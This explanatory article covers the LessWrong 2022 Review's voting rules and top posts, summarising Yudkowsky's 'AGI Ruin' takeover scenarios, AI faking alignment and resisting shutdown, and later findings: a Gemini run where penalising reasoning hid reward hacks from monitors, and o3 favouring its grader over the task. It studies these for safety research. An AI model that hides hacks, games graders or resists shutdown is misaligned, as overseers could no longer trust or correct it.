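# The LessWrong 2022 Review: how a forum ranked a year of writing, much of it on AI risk

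## How the 2022 Review worked

LessWrong is an online forum whose members write about rationality (how to reason and decide well) and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Much of the writing on AI concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level, and alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and these everyday votes add up to a score called karma, which both posts and users have.

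Every winter since 2019, the forum has held the LessWrong Review, in which members nominate, review and vote on posts that are at least a year old. Each Review is named after the year the posts were published, so the 2022 Review, the fifth, ran from December 2023 to the end of January 2024. Voters gave first place to "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone.

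LessWrong delays the Review deliberately. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (Habryka, 2023), the post that opened the process, contrasted the fads and "sweet taste of karma and social approval" of everyday reading with the question of which posts had helped people think better and had survived longer scrutiny. LessWrong's reference page describes the Review as something like the site's peer review, held late enough for hype to fade and flaws to surface. The comparison is loose, because reviewers choose what they review, may review their own posts, and start only after the work has been public for a year or more.

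The organisers also had two practical aims, which Habryka (2024) described in *Vote in the LessWrong review! (LW 2022 Review voting phase)*. They wanted to improve the community's long-term feedback and rewards, and to establish which of the site's ideas its members jointly regard as the best. The team turned the results of the 2018, 2019 and 2020 Reviews into printed books, which sold in the thousands but took four to five months of staff time each and lost money once that time was counted. The team made no book for 2021 or 2022, and instead put the top fifty posts of 2022 on a permanent page, now called Best of LessWrong.

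### Three phases

Preliminary voting opened on 4 December 2023 and lasted two weeks. Each vote nominated a post, and a post needed two votes to advance. Written reviews, which are special comments that assess an old post, followed from 17 December to 14 January 2024. A post needed at least one review to reach the final ballot. Habryka had scheduled the final vote for 14 to 28 January, but it ran from the 15th to the end of the month. The organisers added a day after a voter complained that the ballot was closed on the morning of the 31st. Results came out on 2 February.

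LessWrong's members wrote 5,330 posts in 2022. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (Pace, 2024), 579 of them received at least one preliminary vote, 363 received the two votes needed to be eligible for review, and 168 were reviewed and went on the ballot. Of those, 161 finished with a net positive score. The published list starts at 0, so each post's rank is one higher than its printed number. "AGI Ruin", for example, ranked first but is listed as number 0.

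A post needed at least one review to reach the ballot, and more than half of the eligible posts (195 of 363) dropped out because nobody reviewed them. Members wrote 227 reviews in all. Each of the 168 remaining posts needed one, which left at most 59 second or third reviews, so at least 109 posts reached the ballot with only one review.

The team began the review without settling whether a negative vote could help nominate a post. Habryka's announcement required two votes, positive or negative, but the site's software still required two positive ones. In the comments, one team member saw little point in reviewing posts that fewer than two people thought good. Another replied that a negative vote is very informative, because somebody went out of their way to warn others, and planned to change the software before the review phase. Pace's results post gives the rule simply as two or more votes.

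Sources differ on the number of nominations. RobertM (2023), in *The LessWrong 2022 Review: Review Phase*, gave 339 a few days after the nomination phase ended, while Pace gives 579. RobertM probably counted only posts that had received the required two votes. The same post's figure for the previous year, 291, is also lower than the 452 that Raemon (2023) gives in *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*.

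Pace set the 2022 figures beside those of the previous Review and the first one:

| | 2018 Review | 2021 Review | 2022 Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts written that year | 1,703 | 4,506 | 5,330 |
| Posts nominated | 75 | 452 | 579 |
| Written reviews | 120 | 209 | 227 |
| Voters | 59 | 238 | 333 |
| Votes cast | 1,272 | 2,870 | 5,007 |

The growth since 2018 partly reflects changes in the rules. Only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote in the first Review, and Pace (2020) reported in *2018 Review* that 59 of the 430 eligible users took part. Later Reviews opened the vote to anyone with an old enough account. Nominating a post also became easier, because it took a click instead of a written comment.

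The change from 2021 to 2022 is a fairer comparison. Voters rose by 40% and votes by about 74%, but reviews rose by only 9%. Turnout has risen only a little since then. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (RobertM, 2026) reports 363 voters and 94 reviewers.

### Who was eligible

Habryka's two posts give different rules for who could vote. The December announcement limited voting to accounts registered before January 2022, while the January post said "before 2021". The December rule almost certainly applied. Raemon (2024), in *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, wrote that accounts at least two years old had been able to vote in the past few Reviews, which at the end of 2023 meant accounts from 2021 or earlier. Raemon's cut-off for the 2023 Review was 1 January 2023, the first day of the year under review, and the same pattern gives January 2022 for this one. The cut-off for the 2021 Review had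 been January 2021, so the January post's date looks like text carried over from the year before. That post also linked to the wrong year's ballot until a reader pointed out the error and the organisers corrected it.

When the team used the results, it gave extra weight to votes from users with 1,000 karma or more. According to Raemon, these votes counted three times as much as others.

The rules for posts were looser than those for voters. When a reader asked about "Toy Models of Superposition", a research paper cross-posted to the forum from elsewhere, the organisers said that cross-posts were eligible. They also offered to backdate other work from 2022 so that members could consider it.

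### What a vote cost

On the ballot, a voter could give a post a score of 1 ("good"), 4 ("quite important") or 9 ("extremely important"), a negative score, or 0 for no strong opinion. A 9 moved a post's total nine times as far as a 1 but used up much more than nine times as many of the voter's 500 points.

| Score | Cost in points | Cost per unit of influence | What 500 points buys |
|---|---|---|---|
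| 1 | 1 | 1 | 500 votes, 500 units |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 | 50 votes, 200 units |
| 9 | 45 | 5 | 11 votes, 99 units, 5 points left over |

These prices come from quadratic voting, a system in which the cost of a vote rises roughly with the square of its strength. Pace (2019), in *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review*, proposed it for the first Review with a simple rule: the first unit of influence on a post costs 1 point, the second costs 2, and the nth costs n. A vote of strength n therefore costs

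1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

which gives 10 points for a 4 and 45 for a 9. Under Raemon's post a year later, a commenter objected that these prices are not a quadratic function. They are, though the formula is n(n + 1)/2 and not the plain n² that people often associate with the name, which would give 16 and 81.

Each further unit of a vote uses more of the voter's budget than the last, so that the strength of the vote roughly tracks how much the voter cares. If every unit used the same amount, a voter with a clear favourite would have reason to put the whole budget on it, and the organisers would learn little. With rising amounts, the voter does best to stop when the next unit is no longer worth what it uses. Commenters on Pace's proposal worked through this argument, and some doubted that it would hold up against strategic voting.

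Pace's original design let voters choose any strength. Votes of 5, 8 and 1 on three posts, for example, would use 15 + 36 + 1 = 52 points. Voting this way took Pace about 20 minutes for 75 posts, and took a colleague about two hours. The three fixed scores give up some precision but let voters ignore the arithmetic and just sort posts into good, important and extremely important.

A ballot still counted if the voter spent more than 500 points. Habryka wrote that the voter's votes then "get proportionately downweighted", and Raemon described the same rule the following year as scaling down. This probably means that the site multiplies each of the voter's votes by 500 and divides by the points spent.

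A voter who gives eleven posts a 9 uses 495 points, so every vote counts in full, for a total influence of 99 units. A voter who gives twenty posts a 9 uses 900 points, so each vote is multiplied by 500/900 and counts as 5, for a total of 100 units. The second voter has almost the same total influence as the first, spread over more posts.

"Proportionately" could also mean that the site shrinks the votes until they would cost 500 points. A description of the similar system on the Effective Altruism Forum, a sister site about doing good effectively, counts against this reading. *Effective Altruism: The First Decade (Forum Review)* (2021) states that all users past the threshold exert roughly the same total influence. Simple scaling has that result for anyone who votes only in 9s, whether they cast twelve or a hundred. Under the other reading, the twenty 9s would count as about 6.6 each, or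 132 units together, and the total would keep rising with every further 9.

Even over budget, a voter's total influence still depends on the mix of votes, because weak votes give more influence per point. If the first voter adds a hundred 1s to the eleven 9s, the votes use 595 points. Each 9 then counts as about 7.6 and each 1 as 0.84, so the voter has less influence on their favourites, but their total influence rises from 99 units to about 167.

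The scaling of over-budget votes probably affected few voters. The average voter in the 2022 Review cast 15 votes, and an even split of five 9s, five 4s and five 1s uses 280 points. The average obscures those who cast many more, but Pace also described the scaling as slight.

### Prizes for reviewers

The organisers paid for good reviews because the ballot depended on them. RobertM's post listed what they hoped to see, starting with new information, which could be a fact, a rebuttal of a key argument, or a fresh way of looking at the post. They also wanted reviewers to describe two specific occasions when a post had helped, not just call it helpful. They asked for suggestions on how to improve a post, reflection on how different posts fit into a larger conversation, and brevity where it didn't sacrifice substance.

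Pace announced 31 prizes among the 227 reviews: seven of $200, six of $100 and eighteen of $50, a nominal $2,900. The actual payout was lower, because LessWrong had already paid two of the winners to write reviews and gave them the honour without the money. Habryka had handed out the first round during the review phase, to these users:

| Prize | Reviewer | Post | Own post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | Buck | "Causal Scrubbing" | Yes |
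| $200 | ambigram | "Meadow Theory" | No |
| $200 | LoganStrohl | The "Naturalism" series | Yes |
| $200 | porby | "Why I think strong general AI is coming soon" | Yes |
| $100 | Lee Sharkey | "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders" | Yes |
| $100 | Writer | "Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems" | No |
| $100 | Neel Nanda | "Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 small" | No |
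| $100 | janus | "Simulators" | Yes |
| $50 | Davidmanheim | "It's Probably Not Lithium" | No |
| $50 | Vika | "DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments" | Yes |
| $50 | Vika | "Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1" | Yes |
| $50 | TurnTrout | "Simulators" | No |
| $50 | Jan_Kulveit | "Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome" | No |
| $50 | Alex_Altair | The "Naturalism" series | No |
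| $50 | Neel Nanda | "A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability" | Yes |
| $50 | Screwtape | "Sazen" | No |
| $50 | eukaryote | "Fiber arts, mysterious dodecahedrons, and waiting on 'Eureka!'" | Yes |
| $50 | L Rudolf L | "Review: Amusing Ourselves to Death" | Yes |
| $50 | Duncan Sabien | "Here's the exit." | No |

Ten of these nineteen prizes, and $1,050 of the $1,750, went to authors reviewing their own posts. The organisers had encouraged self-reviews. There is a good case for them, because an author often knows best what has happened to an idea since the post was written, and a public change of mind is valuable. But a post needed one review to reach the ballot, and a self-review counted, so authors could get their own nominated posts onto the ballot.

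The prize money was modest compared with the previous year's. Raemon had already awarded $4,425 when the 2021 review phase had only just ended, and aimed to give at least $50 to $100 for any review that showed some effort (Raemon, 2023, *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*). The 2021 Review also paid authors, including $800 for each of the two top posts (Raemon, 2023, *Prizes for the 2021 Review*).

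Raemon later said the biggest problem with past Reviews was the weak incentive to write thoughtful reviews, and called the prizes a patch. Reviews tended to drop out of sight once the season ended, even when they seriously criticized a post that people kept reading for years. Starting with the 2023 Review, the site has shown any review with at least 10 karma next to the winning post it discusses.

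## First place: "AGI Ruin" and the posts that answered it

Yudkowsky wrote the posts that finished first and second in the final vote, and Paul Christiano's reply to the winner came third. The top ten in *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, counted from 1, were:

| Rank | Post | Author |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| 2 | "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
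| 3 | "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" | Paul Christiano |
| 4 | "Let's think about slowing down AI" | Katja Grace |
| 5 | "Reward is not the optimization target" | Alex Turner |
| 6 | "Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects" | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| 7 | "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" | Gwern Branwen |
| 8 | "Staring into the abyss as a core life skill" | Ben Kuhn |
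| 9 | "You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring" | John Wentworth |
| 10 | "Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI … leads to AI takeover" | Ajeya Cotra |

### "Death With Dignity"

The runner-up, Yudkowsky's "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", appeared on April Fools' Day 2022, two months before the winner. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, and that people working on it should aim to help humanity die with more dignity. Near the end, he left readers to decide whether the post was a joke.

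Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so doubling the odds counts the same whether they go from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 or from 1:2 to even. This gave people a reason to keep working when success looked very unlikely. He also used it to argue against desperate schemes that make sense only if several convenient assumptions are true.

Based on occasional conversations with newcomers, one reviewer would not have been surprised if most people who entered alignment between April 2022 and April 2023 did so mainly because of this post. Many of them had not realised how bad things looked, or had assumed that MIRI had the problem under control. The claim is hard to check, and ChatGPT, released in November 2022, must also have drawn people in during that period.

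### The argument of "AGI Ruin"

"Death With Dignity" largely assumed that the situation was hopeless. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gave the reasons in 43 numbered points. Yudkowsky called it a "poorly organized list of individual rants", but most of the technical points fit into a single chain of reasoning.

He sets a low standard for success, and would accept an AGI that carried out a vital engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also considers the problem solvable in principle. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) in six months. But he claims they are not on course to do it in time, without the textbook, on the first try.

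Yudkowsky first argues that AGI will pass human level, just as the game-playing program AlphaZero surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself (point 1). He argues that such a system could order custom proteins from online laboratories, trick or bribe someone into mixing them, and use the result to build microscopic machines that kill everyone at once (point 2). Researchers can learn from failures in weaker systems, but nobody would survive to correct a serious mistake in this one, so they have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", when they first run a system capable of killing everyone (point 3).

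Careful developers can't avoid this by building only weak systems, because others will build stronger ones (point 5). Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well (point 4). Somebody must therefore use a powerful AI for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one (point 6). His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this and mentions it only to indicate how much power a pivotal act would take. He argues that an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak for any such act (point 7).

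Developers train a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to score better, but they can't do this with outputs that would kill them (point 10). They have to train in safe conditions and rely on good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only in highly capable systems. Such a system might pretend to its developers that it is aligned (point 13), or find for the first time that it has a real chance of overthrowing them (point 14). If capabilities rise quickly, many safeguards could fail at about the same time (point 15).

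Training for a goal also doesn't install that goal (point 16). Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured only passing on genes, yet humans ended up with many other desires and invented contraception. Developers have no general method for putting a chosen goal inside a network, or for checking that it is there (point 17). The scores they give during training are also unreliable, because a system can earn a high score by deceiving or replacing the people who give it (point 18). And a score depends on what the developers or sensors observe, which is not the same as what happened in the world (point 19).

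In points 21 and 22, Yudkowsky explains why he expects capabilities to generalise further than alignment. Training corrects a system's false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but it may not correct a wrong goal, because a system with that goal may still do well on every training example. He also thinks that general intelligence has a relatively simple core that training can find, and that alignment has no equivalent. An AI in an unfamiliar situation would then stay competent but stop behaving well. It would probably also resist shutdown, since it can't achieve its goals once it is switched off (point 23).

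In point 27, Yudkowsky argues that if developers read an AI's thoughts and train against the bad ones, they will partly get better thoughts and partly get bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In the last seven points, he argues that the people working on the problem are making almost no real progress and have no credible plan.

Yudkowsky attributes nearly all the danger to point 3, that there is only one critical try. But a single try is that dangerous only if earlier work teaches too little. Spacecraft engineers also get few second chances, and they succeed by testing most of the parts beforehand. His conclusion depends heavily on the claim in points 10 to 15 that lessons from safe systems carry over badly, and on the reasons for this in points 21 and 22. It also depends on points 5 to 7, because if many modest uses of weaker AI could hold off the danger, nobody would need to make one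 enormous leap. Points 16 to 19 show that training doesn't guarantee a good outcome, but they fall well short of showing that a deadly one is nearly certain.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied on 19 June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists 19 agreements and more than 25 disagreements.

Christiano agreed with much of "AGI Ruin". He thought that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity, and that the world might respond badly even to a risk it recognised. He agreed that people would be in a much better position with a clearer plan made further in advance. He also pointed out that researchers usually choose problems that look solvable, but took up alignment because it matters, with no guarantee that it can be solved.

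In his first disagreement, Christiano accused Yudkowsky of sliding from "you have to get alignment right on the first 'critical' try" to the much stronger claim that nobody can learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. The charge is only partly fair. In point 3 Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems can provide all sorts of information, and in point 13 he discusses producing dangerous behaviour early to study it. But he expects researchers to miss some of the problems that matter, so the two differ over how much the earlier evidence is worth.

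Christiano valued it more highly because he expected gradual progress, with many developers using each small advance before the next one arrived. He thought AI would help with research, including alignment research, well before any system could overpower humanity. He expected early systems to train on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those skills in large projects alongside people.

He also rejected the idea of a pivotal act, arguing that no single action would have to be decisive. Weaker aligned systems could reduce the risk by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger to governments, and using up opportunities that a hostile AI might otherwise exploit.

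The most detailed response in the Review itself was *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, which Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, published about Christiano's post on 27 December 2023. Kosoy traced many of the disagreements to a disagreement about the speed of AI progress, and doubted Christiano's claim that self-improvement is not a crucial threshold. Christiano had argued that when AI first contributes substantially to AI research, it will be no better at it than people are, so progress will speed up only gradually.

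Kosoy's answer starts from a model Christiano had used. In that model, the level of AI, x, grows according to the equation dx/dt = x², so it rises smoothly but becomes infinite at a finite date. Kosoy suggested there could be two such curves, one for AI that helps researchers in ordinary ways and a steeper one for AI designed to improve itself. Progress would follow whichever curve is higher.

In a simple version, growth follows dx/dt = kx², and the time left before it becomes infinite is 1/(kx). Suppose k is ten times larger on the self-improvement curve. Where the curves cross, the level of AI is the same on both, but ten remaining years become one, and years of smooth progress would have given little warning.

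Kosoy also doubted that people could check an AI's work safely by breaking it into small pieces, as Christiano had proposed, because understanding a complex informal argument often requires seeing more than one piece at a time. She sympathised with Christiano's complaint that Yudkowsky was overconfident. But she thought Christiano had missed Yudkowsky's good point that uncertainty about alignment is a reason for more worry, just as something a rocket's designers have overlooked is much more likely to make the rocket explode than to save fuel.

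### Whether people can hold back

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, challenged the list on different grounds in "Let's think about slowing down AI", published in December 2022. Grace argued that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without properly examining the idea. Societies have held back other valuable technologies, including human cloning and some uses of genetic engineering. Grace also questioned the assumption that developers are stuck in an arms race, since racing for an advantage makes much less sense if the winner's own AI is likely to kill the winner too.

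One reviewer thought the post had probably been very influential, because slowing AI down became a much more common goal around the time it appeared, but could not separate the post's effect from everything else that was happening. Another called the idea blindingly obvious, but thought it had been outside the range of acceptable opinion for too long.

Grace's argument bears most directly on point 4, where Yudkowsky wrote that people can't just decide not to build AGI. He allowed an exception, a complete halt to progress in computer hardware and software across the Earth. He later emphasized stopping much more. Replying to Kosoy in the comments, he wrote that he didn't expect theory on paper to work either, and that humanity should "back off and augment intelligence before proceeding". With Nate Soares, MIRI's president, he restated the case for a general audience in the 2025 book *If Anyone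 Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book is about as pessimistic about the technical problem as he was in 2022, but it proposes a political remedy, an international halt.

### How researchers and reviewers received it

Eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, assessed Yudkowsky's points in August 2022. Victoria Krakovna published their opinions in "DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments", which ranked 116th. They broadly agreed that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, and that training may not produce the intended goal. They disagreed most with his claim that a pivotal act is needed, and were divided over whether developers could cooperate to avoid building AGI.

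This pattern resembles Christiano's position more than Yudkowsky's, though eight people from one team are a small sample. In a self-review for the 2022 Review, Krakovna said she had not repeated the survey but expected the overall pattern to hold for the current team, perhaps with some movement towards disagreement. By then, the team was working on nearly everything the original post had listed as a possible implication for its research.

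The winner received far less scrutiny in its own reviews. One reviewer gave *AGI Ruin* a 9 and called it a powerful set of arguments. Another found it solid apart from Yudkowsky's references to himself, but felt better qualified to judge the part about the field than the technical parts. A third said they had stopped reading other people's views on alignment after the post, to develop independent ones. None of the three examined any of the 43 points in detail. A reviewer of Christiano's post thought most people working on the problem were closer to Christiano where he and Yudkowsky disagreed.

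### How the arguments have held up

In April 2026 a LessWrong member who is not an alignment researcher compared the list, point by point, with the AI systems of the time. The member still agreed with most of it, but concluded that four years of progress had fit Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's. The member mainly objected that much of the argument depends on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful", and that Yudkowsky never specifies how powerful that is.

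Christiano's 2022 description of how developers would train and use AI was close to what happened. By 2026, they were training models on huge numbers of short tasks and using them alongside people, most of all in software engineering. This was quite unlike a scenario in which a system goes straight from safe training to inventing nanotechnology.

The reassessment was less convincing on point 8, where Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to solve the problems people want solved will also be able to solve ones they don't. He compares this to driving, where any method that works for red cars also works for blue ones. The member called this wrong in practice, because companies spend billions on training particular skills, and those skills improve much faster than the rest. A commenter replied that developers can push one skill only a little ahead of the others, and that each new generation of models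 improves at almost everything. Another commenter leaned towards the member's view, because training on specific tasks seemed to have improved performance on other tasks so little. The companies probably have the measurements that would settle the question. The answer affects whether they can build an AI that is very useful for alignment research without making it dangerous.

The member also noted that the sharp rise in capabilities described in point 15 had not happened by April 2026. One commenter used an example to show why this offers limited reassurance. If a system's capability starts at -50 and rises by one unit a month, and danger stays at zero until capability passes zero, every release looks safe for about four years. Danger then starts to grow without any jump in capability.

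Christiano's own record and views also complicate the verdict. He gave AI a lower chance than Yudkowsky did of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. A commenter on the reassessment reported a recent conversation in which Christiano put only a 40% chance on a slow takeoff, by which he meant that the economy would double over four years before it first doubled in one. Christiano has described AI's path so far better than Yudkowsky, but they disagree most about more powerful systems, and both expected weaker ones to be fairly manageable.

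Point 23, on shutdown, has the same difficulty. The member observed that AI agents usually accepted new instructions mid-task and didn't try to protect the old ones. A commenter thought it was too early to tell, because current systems don't yet pursue goals very consistently and may get harder to redirect as they become more consistent.

Point 27, on training against a detector of bad thoughts, has more direct evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. Reward hacking means earning a good score without properly doing the task.

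The figures come from the accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the true number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

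In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, and it concerned written reasoning, which is only one way of monitoring an AI. Within those limits, it clearly shows the effect Yudkowsky predicted. Google cites it as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That keeps the reasoning more useful as a warning, but developers need another way to remove the behaviour it reveals.

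## Technical research in the ranking: reward, superposition and other interpretability work

Voters placed argument well above experiment. Most of the top ten posts argue about AI risk, and the first post to report original experiments on the inside of a neural network came 31st. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* gives these places to the best-known technical posts:

| Rank | Post | What it offers |
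|---|---|---|
| 5 | "Reward is not the optimization target" | An argument about what training with rewards produces |
| 15 | "Simulators" | A way to think about language models |
| 31 | "A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking" | Experiments on a very small network |
| 34 | "Causal Scrubbing" | A method for testing explanations of networks |
| 67 | "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders" | An interim report on experiments |
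| 73 | "Toy Models of Superposition" | Experiments on very small networks |
| 82 | "Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 small" | Lessons from taking apart a real language model |

### What training produces

In reinforcement learning, an AI system receives a numerical reward for what it does, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a system trained this way doesn't necessarily try to maximise reward, though researchers and textbooks often describe it as doing so.

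If a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens whatever led the AI to do so, such as the ability to spot rubbish and grab it. If the AI later works out what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize the button, because its thoughts about the button never earned a reward. Turner answered the objection that training selects for systems that get high reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything that always goes with reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object, training for reward also trains the AI to reach red objects.

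Turner defined a reward optimiser as a system that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. He thought such a system was possible but not the default outcome. Olli Järviniemi reviewed Turner's essay, ranked it among the top posts of the year and agreed that some people treat reward maximisation as true by definition. Järviniemi later retracted the review, partly in deference to people who disagreed with Turner. Järviniemi then reinstated it with a clarification that various forms of reward-seeking are very likely.

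By 2025 language models often cheated on programming tasks, for example by hardcoding a test's expected answers. In December 2025 Turner argued that this kind of reward hacking didn't refute the essay, because the models were exploiting badly specified tasks, while a reward optimiser would go after the reward signal itself. He cited an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, towards rewriting its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) divides the term differently, into exploiting a flawed reward during training and cheating on a task given in the prompt.

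Turner did concede a mistake. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so this later training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously. Some commenters doubted that the distinction matters much in practice, since a model that will do anything to satisfy its grader is a problem even if it wouldn't overwrite its reward value.

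The newest evidence is harder to reconcile with his forecast. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and company leaders who prefer the opposite style. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. If the first copy then used the style in 70% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap in the grader's favour would be 40 percentage points.

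The researchers applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while the gaps between other authorities stayed comparatively flat and near zero. In another test, a user asked a late version for a random odd number. It found a stray note that a grader rewarded even numbers, and answered 4.

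That answer puts reward ahead of the task, as Turner's definition describes, but one answer can't show that the model does so reliably. The measurement also can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that uses it as a means to something else. Turner is still right that a model trained by reinforcement learning isn't by definition a reward optimiser, but his prediction that training would rarely produce one in practice looks weaker than it did.

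"Simulators", by the pseudonymous writer janus, is about models trained only to predict the next piece of text. Early alignment writers had speculated about a few kinds of AI, including an agent with a built-in goal, as Scott Alexander explained on his blog Astral Codex Ten. According to janus, a text predictor is more like a physics engine. It can produce many characters, depending on the prompt, and their goals are not the model's own.

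Reviewers disagreed about whether the post was wrong, obvious or useful. One reviewer, whose review is collected in *Reviews (All Years)*, called the core thesis wrong, pointing out that a web page might list the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The page's writer started with the primes and multiplied them, but a model predicting the text in order has to factor the product, which it can't do by imitating the writer. In a self-review, janus called most of the post obvious and uncontroversial. Another reviewer had felt the same at first, but found that having a name for the idea saved them from making many separate arguments against other people's mistakes.

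Defenders replied that "simulation" refers to the text unfolding word by word, and that nobody was claiming the network contains a working model of the writer. The critic then asked what the idea predicts, since a chess program also plays out a game move by move. One commenter answered that AlphaZero, given the first 20 moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, won't continue like Carlsen because it was trained to win, while a system trained to predict games would. "Simulators" is therefore a useful description of models trained purely on prediction, but it fits current assistants less well, because developers also train them heavily with reinforcement learning.

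### Reverse-engineering a small network

One complaint in "AGI Ruin" was that developers can't check which goals a network has learned. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what a trained network computes internally, might eventually let them do this. The highest-ranked example, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), explained almost completely how one very small network works.

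In grokking, a network learning a simple mathematical task first memorises the examples and fails on new ones, then much later suddenly starts getting new ones right. Nanda and Lieberum studied this with addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

They found that the network had learned to treat numbers as angles. It turns each input into sines and cosines at a few frequencies, then combines them with a standard identity:

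cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the inputs and w sets the frequency. For each possible answer c, the network in effect computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. A single frequency separates the candidates poorly. At the lowest frequency, an answer that is off by 1 still scores about 0.998. The network adds up the cosines for several frequencies, which makes the right answer stand out.

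Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could track how it formed. They disabled part of it at different points in training and measured how much worse the network performed. This effect grew smoothly, starting well before the network suddenly improved on new examples, so the network had been building the general solution while it still relied on memorized examples.

In his self-review, Nanda called this one of the coolest pieces of research he had done, and valued it mainly as proof that researchers can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network. The paper based on the post received over 100 citations in less than a year, though he thought a decent share of the citing papers mentioned it only to show that the field exists.

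He also thought people often overrated the work. Grokking needs the right amount of data. With slightly more, the network generalises immediately, and with slightly less, it only memorises. The techniques were specific to modular addition, and readers underestimated how much harder even a one-layer language model would be to interpret. He thought further work on such toy mathematical problems had little left to offer.

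Nanda hoped the algorithm would be relevant to how language models add. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that several mid-sized language models represent numbers partly as positions on circles and add them by a related method. This makes the algorithm more interesting than Nanda's review suggested, but it doesn't make the rest of a language model any easier to interpret.

Nanda's work on Othello-GPT isn't among the 161 posts listed in the 2022 Review because he published it in March 2023, which made it eligible for the 2023 Review instead. Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained a small model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. They found that its internal activity encoded the state of the board, but they needed a second neural network to read it. Nanda showed that a much simpler linear readout works if it distinguishes the current player's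 pieces from the opponent's, instead of black from white.

### Testing whether an explanation is right

A plausible explanation of a network can still be wrong. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed causal scrubbing to measure how much of a network's behaviour an explanation accounts for. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues complained in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that there had been little work on this problem.

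Suppose someone claims that one part of a language model responds only to the previous word. A researcher runs the model on a text, but replaces that part's activity with its activity on a different text that has the same previous word. If the claim is true, the model should perform about as well as before. Causal scrubbing makes every replacement that a hypothesis allows and measures the performance that remains:

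share explained = (baseline error − scrubbed error) / (baseline error − original error)

The baseline is the error when the output has no connection to the input. If the original error is 2 and the baseline is 4, a scrubbed error of 3.3 gives a share of 35%.

The researchers tried the method on a two-layer model's ability to continue repeated text, which interpretability researchers believed they understood fairly well. *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, a set of notes on the work, reports that the first hypothesis explained only 35% of the model's performance and a revised one explained 86%. Among other changes, the revision let the model compare three consecutive tokens (pieces of text) instead of one.

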